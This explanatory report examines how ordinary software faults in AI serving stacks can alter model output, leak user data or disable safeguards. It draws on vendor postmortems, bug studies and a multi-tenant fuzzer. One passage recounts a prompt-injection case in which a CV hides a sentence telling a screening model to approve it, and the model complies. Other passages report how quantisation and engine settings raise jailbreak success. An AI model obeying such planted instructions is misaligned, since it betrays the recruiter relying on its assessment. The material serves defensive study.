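# Conventional software flaws in AI serving stacks as a safety risk

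## What is an AI serving stack, and what counts as a conventional flaw in it?

A large language model is stored as a large set of learned numbers called weights. Other programs must load the weights, feed them text and return the result to the user. The serving stack is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's reply, apart from the weights. Much of it is ordinary web infrastructure, such as login checks, queues, caches, databases and logs. The unusual part is the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes the output. Widely used engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, whose code is public.

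Safety tests mostly measure what a model has learned, for instance whether it refuses dangerous requests. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* that such tests generally treat the engine underneath as a stable base, which leaves the serving layer under-tested. The question is how much harm ordinary faults in that layer can do compared with a badly behaved model.

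### One request, from login to log

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the shop's chat window and asks where her parcel is. The site checks who she is, attaches her account number to the request, and sends it to a gateway. A gateway is a service that passes requests to one or more models and usually holds the keys to them (secret strings that a model's provider accepts as proof of a paying customer). An input filter, often a second and smaller model, then checks the message for things the shop does not want to serve. The filter is a safeguard, a control that should prevent or detect harm. Its designers have to decide whether a crash lets requests through unchecked (failing open) or blocks them all, leaving customers without an answer (failing closed).

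The model receives much more text than a question about a parcel. The harness is the software around a model that builds its prompts, keeps its history and runs its tools. It combines the shop's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, a description of each tool the model may use and, at the end, the question. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls, and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The wider sense used here is closer to that of Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University. The model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so anything the harness leaves out of the prompt is unavailable to it.

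A busy service runs many copies of a model, and a router has to pick one for each request. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains that vLLM scores each engine by multiplying its number of waiting requests by four and adding the number already running, then picks the engine with the lowest score. An engine with two waiting and ten running scores 18, so it is chosen over one with four waiting and three running, which scores 19. A mistake in that calculation would only cause delays, but other routing mistakes can change answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, related to how much text a model can take in at once, that affected 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour.

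The stack then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the engine puts the request in a queue. Each step has to load all the weights from memory whether it serves one request or a hundred, so the engine batches requests to avoid wasting the chip's capacity. Under continuous batching, which *Vesta* (2026) describes as the usual technique, new requests join without waiting for the current batch to finish. Gordic explains that vLLM joins the batched requests into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks so that each request draws only on its own text. Tenant isolation is the guarantee that one customer's requests and data cannot affect or reach another's. Because different customers' requests share a chip, this guarantee depends at this point on the engine handling the position numbers and masks correctly, not on separate machines.

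The engine computes the reply in two phases, as *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) describes. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results, a "key" and a "value", for every token. In decode, it produces the reply token by token, and at each step it reads the whole store and adds one entry. This store, called the KV cache, spares the engine from recomputing results for earlier tokens. It also takes up a lot of memory. *Vesta* puts the cache for a single 64,000-token request to one model, Hy3, at 10 gigabytes, or roughly 160 kilobytes per token.

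With prefix caching, an engine reuses results it has already computed for the start of a prompt. Every chat at the shop opens with the same standing instructions, so the second customer's request can reuse the results from the first. In vLLM, according to Gordic, the engine cuts the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a fingerprint for each full block from its tokens, the previous block's fingerprint and some optional extras. If two fingerprints match, the prompts are the same from the first token to the end of that block. One of the extras is a "salt", a value that limits reuse to requests with the same salt, so that an operator can stop customers from sharing cached results. When a request finishes, its blocks return to a common pool. The engine has to delete a block's old fingerprint before a later request overwrites the block, or another request could match that fingerprint and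 reuse the wrong results.

Each decode step produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sampling uses those scores to choose the next token. The simplest rule picks the token with the highest score. More often, the engine draws at random, giving token *i* with score *zᵢ* the probability exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*). A higher temperature *T* spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and a "top-k" setting limits the draw to the *k* highest-scoring tokens. A sampling fault changes the text the customer reads even though the scores are intact. The other two bugs in InfoQ's account were sampling faults: a wrong setting on some servers corrupted token generation, and a compiler error disrupted the top-k step for Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

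The engine turns the tokens back into text and an output filter checks it. In the parcel case, the first output is a request, in an agreed format, to look up the order. The model cannot open the shop's database, so the harness checks that this tool is allowed, runs the query with the shop's credentials and adds the result to the prompt. The process then repeats from routing onwards, and the second output is the reply that the customer sees. Software that lets a model read data or act in another system is called a tool integration, and much of it follows a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

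Nearly every component writes to a log, and detailed logs are useful for security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. But following this advice carelessly creates a second copy of every private conversation.

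The owner of the shop relies on each of these components for something specific:

| Step | What the owner relies on it to do | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Establish who is asking and what they may reach | A stranger gets a customer's access |
| Gateway | Guard the keys and pass each request to the right model | An intruder can use every model behind it |
| Input filter | Check every request | Forbidden requests reach the model |
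| Prompt assembly | Supply the right instructions and the right history | The model replies without its rules, or from the wrong conversation |
| Routing | Choose a server with the right set-up | Answers get worse for some users and not others |
| Batching | Keep strangers' requests apart on a shared chip | One customer's request slows or changes another's |
| Engine and KV cache | Compute correctly, and reuse results only where reuse is valid | A reply draws on somebody else's text |
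| Sampling | Pick tokens by the chosen rule | A sound model produces wrong or garbled words |
| Output filter | Check every reply | Forbidden text reaches the user |
| Tool calls | Run only permitted actions on permitted data | Someone reads or changes records that the owner had closed to them |
| Logging | Keep an accurate record, and keep it private | Conversations leak, or nobody can reconstruct an incident |

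### Faulty software and misbehaving models

A conventional software flaw is a fault in ordinary code or configuration that would be a fault whatever the model had learned. Model misbehaviour is harmful or unwanted output or action that comes from what the model learned in training. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the problem would remain with a different model in the same stack. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives an example of each. An inference server (a machine running an engine) that strangers can use without a login is an infrastructure failure, because the problem remains when the model is replaced. A model that consistently complies with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals, is an alignment failure that running the server well would not fix.

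A customer who gets a confident wrong answer cannot tell whether the model made it up or a cache supplied the wrong text. Brachfeld (2026), in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, reports that users often assume the model made it up. The engine may not show any sign of the fault either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, sorted 929 bugs from the public records of five engines. Crashes, which are easy to notice, made up 65%. Unexpected output accounted for 13%, and hidden errors that no check detected for 1%. Many bugs in these last two categories are silent failures, which produce wrong results with no crash or error message. The 1% is almost certainly too low, since people report only what they notice.

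Most of the flaws are of familiar types. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 295 security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model components, and found no new class of coding weakness. The most common weakness, with 24 entries, was code injection, in which a program runs text from an outsider as code. The advisories also included missing login checks.

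### Accidents, attacks and two borderline cases

Some flaws cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's answers got worse in the summer of 2025 without anyone attacking the company, and its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the bugs from 5 August to 4 September. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. Known vulnerabilities get an entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue, often with a severity score out of 10 (CVSS). Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that issue these entries must leave out faults with no security impact. They also may not decide on the type of technology alone, so AI software gets no exemption. A count of CVEs will therefore miss most accidents like Anthropic's, however many users they affect. An accidental fault becomes a vulnerability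 once someone learns to trigger it at will and gain by it.

Prompt injection has features of both a conventional flaw and model misbehaviour. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a candidate's CV. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Developers fixed a similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, by passing data in a form that the database can never treat as a command. A language model can't separate commands from data in this way, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens. A better-trained model might ignore the hidden sentence, so by the swap test this is misbehaviour. But the damage depends on what the harness lets the model do, which is a matter of ordinary software. A system that can send out job offers can do more harm than one that only shows a recruiter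 a score. David C therefore puts more weight on fixed limits to a model's tools than on attempts to screen out bad text. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that most vulnerabilities in language-model software are conventional, and puts those with the model "in the loop" in a separate class. About half of that class is rated critical, a far larger share than among the conventional ones.

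Bad configuration is also borderline, because the code may be working exactly as its manual describes. Under the CVE rules, an engine whose server asks for no password should count as vulnerable if it ships that way and the documentation hardly mentions it. It should not count if the login is on by default and an administrator turns it off despite having a clear manual. A stranger who finds the server can get in either way. Both cases are conventional flaws, since the definition above covers configuration, but only the first will appear in the catalogue. Liu and colleagues also discarded reports caused by users misusing an engine. Both sets of figures therefore leave out operators' own mistakes, and there is no reason to think these are rare.

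### Four routes to harm

Faults at different steps can cause the same kind of harm. A faulty router, cache or sampler can change the words that reach the user, who may act on them, even though the model's weights are unchanged. Other faults expose data by sending a stored prompt, a log or a stranger's conversation to someone who should not have it. These leaks can be serious even when every answer is correct, because people tell chatbots about their health, their debts and their employers' plans.

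The owner can also lose control of a machine. The worst case is remote code execution, where an outsider can run their own programs on it. An intruder can steal keys from a gateway or model weights from an inference server, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's safeguards.

Last, a flaw may stop a safeguard from working. For example, a filter may fail open, letting everything through when it breaks, or a monitor may stop recording for a week before anyone notices. Unlike the other routes, this one does no damage alone, but it removes a barrier against a misbehaving model or a malicious user. The resulting harm has two causes, so it is hard to count damage from software separately from damage from models.

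A single fault can create a safety risk in several ways, but many faults create none. Crashes made up most of what Liu and colleagues counted, and a crash that takes down a shop's chat window for an hour is a nuisance. A crash becomes a safety matter if people depended on the service for something urgent, or if the component that crashed was a safeguard.

### Two forms of the thesis

The strong form of the thesis is that conventional flaws in serving stacks cause as much harm as model misbehaviour. Testing it requires measuring both kinds of harm on one scale, such as money lost, people affected or (much harder) the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The weaker form is that such flaws cause enough harm to belong in safety evaluation and in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Supporting this form requires only finding serious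 harms that no test of the model alone could have caught.

People who write about the subject do not always make clear which of these they mean. Alan Liu, one of the Maryland researchers behind the work that Brachfeld reports, says that "A secure model on an insecure serving layer is still a compromised system." This may well be true, but it leaves open how often a bad stack undoes a good model and how much harm it does. Liu of the United Nations University argues that testing a model alone is not enough to judge a deployed agent (a model that acts through tools), because the results depend on the model and harness together. This is the weaker form, at least for agents. A respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, goes further, placing the vulnerability in the AI system rather than the model and concluding that model developers should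 not carry the main responsibility for it. Even that is a claim about where security faults sit, while the strong form needs a claim about totals. A single well-documented incident provides almost no evidence about totals, though it can strongly support the weaker form.

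## How can a bug change what a model says when the model has not changed?

Ordinary software controls which text reaches a model, how the chips carry out the arithmetic and which token the sampler picks, so a bug in that software can change a reply while the model's weights stay the same. A small fault can have a large effect, because one wrong token early in a reply can alter every token after it.

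On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering people with nonsense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimisation that introduced a bug in the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for tokens. Inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a graphics chip, were returning wrong results on certain hardware set-ups, so the numbers were slightly wrong and the sentences made no sense. This bug was obvious to anyone reading the replies, but Anthropic's faults of 2025 were much harder to spot because most replies stayed normal.

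### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so the same weights run with different code on each. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how the routing, configuration and compiler faults mentioned earlier arose. All three faults were active at once in late August.

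The first fault began on 5 August, when the router started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing those servers for a new context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first, the misrouted requests made up 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, accidentally sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% on 31 August. Anthropic does not explain why short requests got worse answers on the long-context servers.

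The routing was also "sticky," so once a wrong server had answered someone, it would probably get the follow-up questions too. Some people therefore had problems for a whole conversation while others using the same model noticed nothing. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of those who used Claude Code, its programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud the misrouted share never rose above 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

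The configuration fault began on 25 August, when engineers deployed a wrong setting to the Google chips (TPUs) behind Anthropic's own service. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

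The compiler fault affected how Claude's sampler ranks tokens. The sampler uses a rule called top-p, which ranks tokens by probability and keeps only the most likely ones, adding them until their probabilities reach a combined threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. The model is too big for one chip, so dozens of chips have to compare results to produce the ranking. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the ranking when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the sampler should always choose that token.

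The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. The model computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processor works in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) moved some steps to 32 bits. The 16-bit format has no value between 0.5 and about 0.504, so it would store a probability of 0.501, for example, as 0.5. If one step uses the most likely token's probability of 0.501 as a cut-off and another compares the stored 0.5 with it, the token fails the test even though the cut-off came from its own probability.

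In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote their sampling code and removed an earlier workaround because they believed the rewrite had fixed the underlying problem. They did not know that the workaround had also been masking a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most likely tokens quickly but can make small errors among the unlikely ones. For some batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The outcome also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

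Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after matching users' complaints to the bug. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the bug in that model. It then switched to an exact version of top-k and accepted a slight loss of efficiency.

### Why the tests missed them

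Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and try the change on a small group first. None of this caught the faults, partly because so few requests were affected. Misrouting 0.8% of requests could lower the average score on a test by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model that scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, so a drop of that size would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the real drop was probably smaller still. The company admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

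User complaints were the better signal, but they were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with that day's routine-looking change to load balancing. Its privacy rules also slowed the work by restricting when and how engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. Engineers therefore often could not see the bad replies they needed to reproduce. Looser rules would probably have shortened the search, but would also have exposed private conversations to more staff.

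Anthropic's incident log shows that the diagnosis remained uncertain. On 9 September the company reported two faults, both already resolved, and three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the detail in the postmortem but called the episode "a very bad month in terms of model reliability". The percentages all come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them.

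Afterwards, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and built evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on the live servers, where the routing fault had been, and to build debugging tools that respect users' privacy.

### The Claude Code bug of spring 2026

A fault further from the model can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, to three changes in the harness. The API and the inference layer were working normally.

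When Claude works on a programming task, it writes out its reasoning. The harness normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it made an edit or called a tool. Prefix caching makes this long history cheap to resend, but the service deletes the cached results after a period of inactivity, and a returning user must then pay to process the whole history again.

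On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to cut that cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, send the shortened history, and then go back to keeping everything. Because of a bug, every request for the rest of the session instead made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning.

For example, a programmer might return from lunch and ask Claude to fix a failing test. Claude works out which of two similar files contains the fault and edits it. A couple of turns later, the history still contains the edit but not Claude's reason for choosing that file. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness treated it as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning behind the current step. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic thinks the same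 bug caused some users to hit their usage limits early, because the constantly changing history no longer matched the cache.

The faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check single pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April. It later tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug as long as it could also see the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

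InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) accurately describes all three changes as "product-layer changes", but the other two were deliberate and worked as intended. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses were making the program look frozen. Users preferred better answers to faster ones, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

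Neither medium effort nor the short-reply instruction fits the definition of a conventional flaw. Medium effort was a trade-off that customers disliked. The instruction did harm because of how particular models responded to it, and another model might have followed it without trouble. The caching bug, however, would have been a fault with any model that relies on its earlier reasoning. Counting all three as software flaws would make the record look worse than it is. Still, users could not tell the three apart, and Anthropic's pre-release tests caught neither the bug nor the damage from the short-reply instruction.

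Anthropic's remedies include having more of its staff use exactly the version that the public gets. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to the standing instructions, and gradually roll out changes that might make the model less capable.

### What users report in public engines

Companies rarely publish this much about their own faults, but the bug records of open-source engines are public. Liu and colleagues began their study of 929 bugs with 2,488 closed reports on llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, filed up to 1 December 2024. They drew a random sample for each engine and removed the false reports. Two researchers built a set of categories from half of the remaining reports, then each classified the other half independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.93 on symptoms and 0.87 on causes.

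| Symptom | What happens | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | The engine stops | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | The text or the numbers are wrong | 122 | 13% |
| Feature failure | The engine runs, but one function does not work | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal performance | Replies are slow, or memory use is far from normal | 53 | 6% |
| Hang | The engine runs but stops responding | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | Something is wrong inside, with no warning | 12 | 1% |

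The counts add up to slightly more than 929 because a few bugs had two symptoms. Of the 929 bugs, over 35% did not show up as crashes. Many crashes happen during engine installation or model conversion, before any user is involved. Of the 664 bugs that occurred during start-up or service, about 45% did not show up as crashes, and 18% produced unexpected output.

Liu and colleagues sort the causes into 28 types. The most common, with 184 cases, is a wrongly implemented algorithm. In one such case, vLLM miscalculated the positions of tokens in the text, which changed the model's replies. Another type is poor handling of simultaneous work. In llama.cpp, for example, several workers shared a sampler variable when each should have had its own. Configuration errors, taken together, account for 23% of the causes.

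The study sorts 102 bugs that produced wrong text by symptom. The output contained garbled characters in 37 cases, meaningless sentences in 20, abnormal length in 15 and endless repetition in 13. In the other 17, the output differed between set-ups that should have agreed. A reader can notice the first four symptoms without knowing the right answer, but a fluent wrong reply would be recorded only if somebody compared two engines. Eight of the 12 silent errors came from conversion tools that wrote a complete-looking but incorrect model file.

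The percentages are more accurate for the sample than for the engines in general. The researchers sampled each engine separately, so vLLM makes up less than a third of the final 929 reports, although it supplied nearly half of the original ones. The engines have also changed a good deal since 2024.

### Do worse answers mean less safe ones?

Anthropic's two reports show that a model's behaviour can shift for weeks before anyone finds out why, but not that its safety behaviour shifted. The 2025 postmortem lists safety evaluations among the usual checks that missed the faults, but it gives no refusal rates before, during or after the faults. In the Claude Code report, the odd tool choices come closest to a safety issue, and Anthropic does not mention any that caused damage.

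A bug could make a model either more or less safe. A refusal often begins with the first few words of a reply, so a fault that discards the most likely token at that point might turn a refusal into an answer. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning might no longer have its reason for leaving a file alone. But a fault could just as well make a model refuse more often, and garbled text is less useful to everyone, including criminals.

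Researchers have measured how changes in the serving stack affect refusals, mostly by varying ordinary settings on small open models. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on the same type of chip through five engines and a reference implementation. They kept the prompts the same, sent one request at a time and always chose the most likely token. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the success rate of a standard set of jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. A large loss of quality can also occur without a loss of safety. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the same prompts consistently, even though its score on a school mathematics test was ten points lower under the Ollama engine than under the reference implementation.

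Pape and colleagues traced much of the lost accuracy to two Ollama defaults. One penalises repeated words, and the other adds a beginning-of-text marker even when the caller has supplied a finished prompt. Removing the extra marker raised Llama's mathematics score by 8.3 points, so a small mistake in a prompt template can noticeably lower a model's accuracy. They did not investigate what caused the difference in jailbreak rates.

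Batching has a much smaller effect. A chip rounds after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with batch size. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared replies to the same prompts at different batch sizes. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that 0.51% of the safety results changed. One reviewer read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. In a wider comparison of 15 models, 159 replies moved towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had already looked sensitive to batch size. Of these, 22 changed under standard vLLM and none changed in a mode that removes the influence of batch size, so the changes in those cases came from the serving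 software.

Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same, because an operator can apply it to the KV cache alone. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that, in tests on 320 harmful requests, cutting the cache from 16 bits to 8 led models to comply with between 0.9% and 10% of the requests they had previously refused. At 2 bits, an extreme setting, the range was 50% to 96%. The overall refusal rate can hide such changes. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 65% to 77%, yet the model complied with 12% of the requests it had refused before.

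More often, operators quantise the weights. This changes the numbers in the file, although people usually still call it the same model. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. In formats with five or more bits, refusal rates shifted by less than three points, according to the model that judged the replies. No model in the study was larger than about seven billion parameters. Taken with Llama's steady resistance under Ollama, these results mean that quality does not reliably indicate safety in either direction.

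Averages across models can also hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measures how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests. The average rate was 18.6% at full 16-bit precision and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one small Qwen model's rate rose by 22 percentage points and a slightly larger one's fell by 15. No change at 8 bits was statistically significant.

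It is unclear how much of this is due to quantisation itself. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) points out that earlier audits disagree about the direction of the effect, and that none compared it with the effect of another error of the same size. This gap is serious for anyone choosing a number format, but it matters less for the study of bugs, since a bug is itself an unplanned error. Evidence on random errors is mixed. The same paper cites work in which modest random changes to the weights left average safety intact, and other work in which added noise weakened it.

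Evidence on prompt templates is thinner. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests small models trained to imitate larger ones, using prompts with and without the usual chat format. Training in the chat format had made the models easier to attack than the originals with either kind of prompt, but by different amounts. The paper mainly studies training, so it is only indirect evidence of what a broken template would do in a running service.

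None of these experiments recreated a bug from a real incident and counted refusals with and without it. Their results for settings plausibly extend to bugs, because a bug can put a service into a setting nobody chose. Liu and colleagues found 17 cases of mismatched precision, including one in which a model converted at 8 bits ran on an engine set for 16 and produced wrong tokens. It is unknown how much such a fault would change refusals in a large commercial model. Anthropic could find out for Claude by restoring one of its old faults on a test server and rerunning its safety evaluations. Anyone with the older versions of the open engines and a suitable chip could run the same kind of test on those engines.

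## How do faults in caches and logs expose users' data?

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from another user's chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the leak to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connects programs to a database called Redis. ChatGPT cached user information in Redis so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request.

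The servers kept a pool of open connections to this cache and assigned one to each request. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, with queries going in and answers coming out in the same order. Suppose Alice's request stops after the server has sent her query but before it has collected the answer. The connection returns to the pool with Alice's answer still in it. The server then assigns that connection to Bob's request, sends a query for Bob's details and reads the first answer in the queue, which is Alice's. Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data, and the second user got an error message. If the type matched, the server accepted the data as valid and showed it to the second user.

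At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made users much more likely to receive each other's data. Until 10 a.m., some could also have seen other people's payment details. OpenAI estimates that this may have affected 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and each card's type, expiry date and last four digits, but not full card numbers. Another user could see them only by opening the subscription page or a misaddressed confirmation email, so OpenAI believes that very few people's details were seen. The first message of a new conversation may also have leaked.

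OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch. It also added a check that data returned by the cache belongs to the user who requested it, which should catch similar mix-ups from other causes. A check like this is harder to add to an inference engine, because its KV cache normally doesn't record which customer an entry came from and saves work by letting different requests share entries.

### Testing an engine with many users at once

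Engines share chips, memory and cached results between unrelated customers because a separate chip for each customer would sit idle most of the time. Some engines also serve LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that tailor a model to one customer while everyone shares the main weights. Zhao and colleagues define isolation as correct when a reply depends only on its own prompt and on any sharing the operator has deliberately set up. A test that sends one request at a time cannot show whether an engine meets this standard.

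In May 2026 the group, based mostly at the University of Maryland, published GRIEF, a fuzzer that sends many requests at once. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. GRIEF alters a "trace", whereas most fuzzers alter a single file or message. A trace is a timed script that sets out when each client in a group sends a request, cancels it, waits or disconnects. Every request in the script is valid. GRIEF runs a trace on a live server, records signs such as delays and memory use, and keeps the traces that produce unusual behaviour. It then makes new traces by shifting events in time, adding or removing events, or joining parts of different traces.

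Recognising a failure is difficult because an engine that is working correctly can also give different replies to the same prompt. GRIEF groups requests made from artificial prompts into families with identical text, so differences between replies within a family cannot come from the wording. After each trace, it checks for timeouts, stalls, very slow first tokens, corrupted output and cache memory the engine failed to release. It queues anything suspicious for replay under controlled conditions, with the sampler set to always choose the most likely token.

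If the replayed text differs from the original, GRIEF goes to the first token where they part. It computes

Δ = log *p*(replayed token) − log *p*(original token),

taking both probabilities from the replay. If the original token is still among the top candidates and Δ is below a small tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the case as a near-tie, which rounding could have tipped either way. For instance, suppose the original reply contained "63" and the replay contains "87". With probabilities of 0.47 for "63" and 0.48 for "87", Δ is about 0.02 and rounding is a reasonable explanation. With probabilities of 0.001 and 0.95, Δ is almost 7, and rounding isn't. When the engine also reports what its cache is doing, GRIEF can look for stored blocks that requests have wrongly shared. It reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the reruns. These rules keep false alarms down, but they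 will also discard some real faults that rarely repeat.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on vLLM and eight hours on SGLang, using a version of Qwen 2.5 with only half a billion parameters so that the tests would go quickly. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers of the engines reproduced and confirmed ten of these, and two received CVEs. The paper's breakdown covers only 13:

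| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or loss of response | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These rows account for all ten confirmed cases, so the other two must be unconfirmed. According to Brachfeld, the totals had risen to 16 vulnerabilities and four CVEs by July 2026, but the number of confirmed cases was still ten. Broken isolation is the largest class and the only one in which developers confirmed every case.

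### Contaminated answers, delays and crashes

Zhao and colleagues tested how broken isolation affects users, using one of the confirmed cache faults and a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They gave the model school mathematics problems alone on the server, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. They repeated each test ten times. The ordinary request made no difference to the answers, but the triggering request changed some of them.

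In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. On its own, the model correctly answered 87 every time. With the fault active, it answered 63 every time, because it left the friend's 24 out of the final sum. The explanation was fluent, the answer was in the right format and the server reported no error.

Another example is weaker evidence of a wrong answer. The model reached the correct result, 20, but then expressed doubt and repeated the calculation until it ran out of space. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40. The fault had clearly disturbed the reply, although the model never gave 40 as its answer. In a third kind of failure, the model gave an answer first and then tried to justify it.

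These tests show that one customer's request can corrupt another's answer, but not that it can reveal another customer's text. When the researchers replaced the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the victim's corrupted reply stayed the same, so an attacker could not use the prompt's wording to control what the wrong answer said. The paper describes one symptom as a wrong value copied from another request, but this is hard to reconcile with the baby-outfits example, where the model drops a number from the question it was asked. Brachfeld reports that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another's session, which would be a much more serious privacy breach. That report may refer to findings made after May, but the published experiments do not demonstrate such a leak.

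The slowdowns threaten access to the service more than privacy. In a test on vLLM, eight clients sent normal requests while a ninth repeatedly sent a valid but disruptive one. Before the disruption, the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the eight clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server stayed up and reported no error, and the wait returned to normal when the ninth client stopped. The delays occurred because the program loop that schedules all requests kept losing processor time, which left the GPU idle for stretches.

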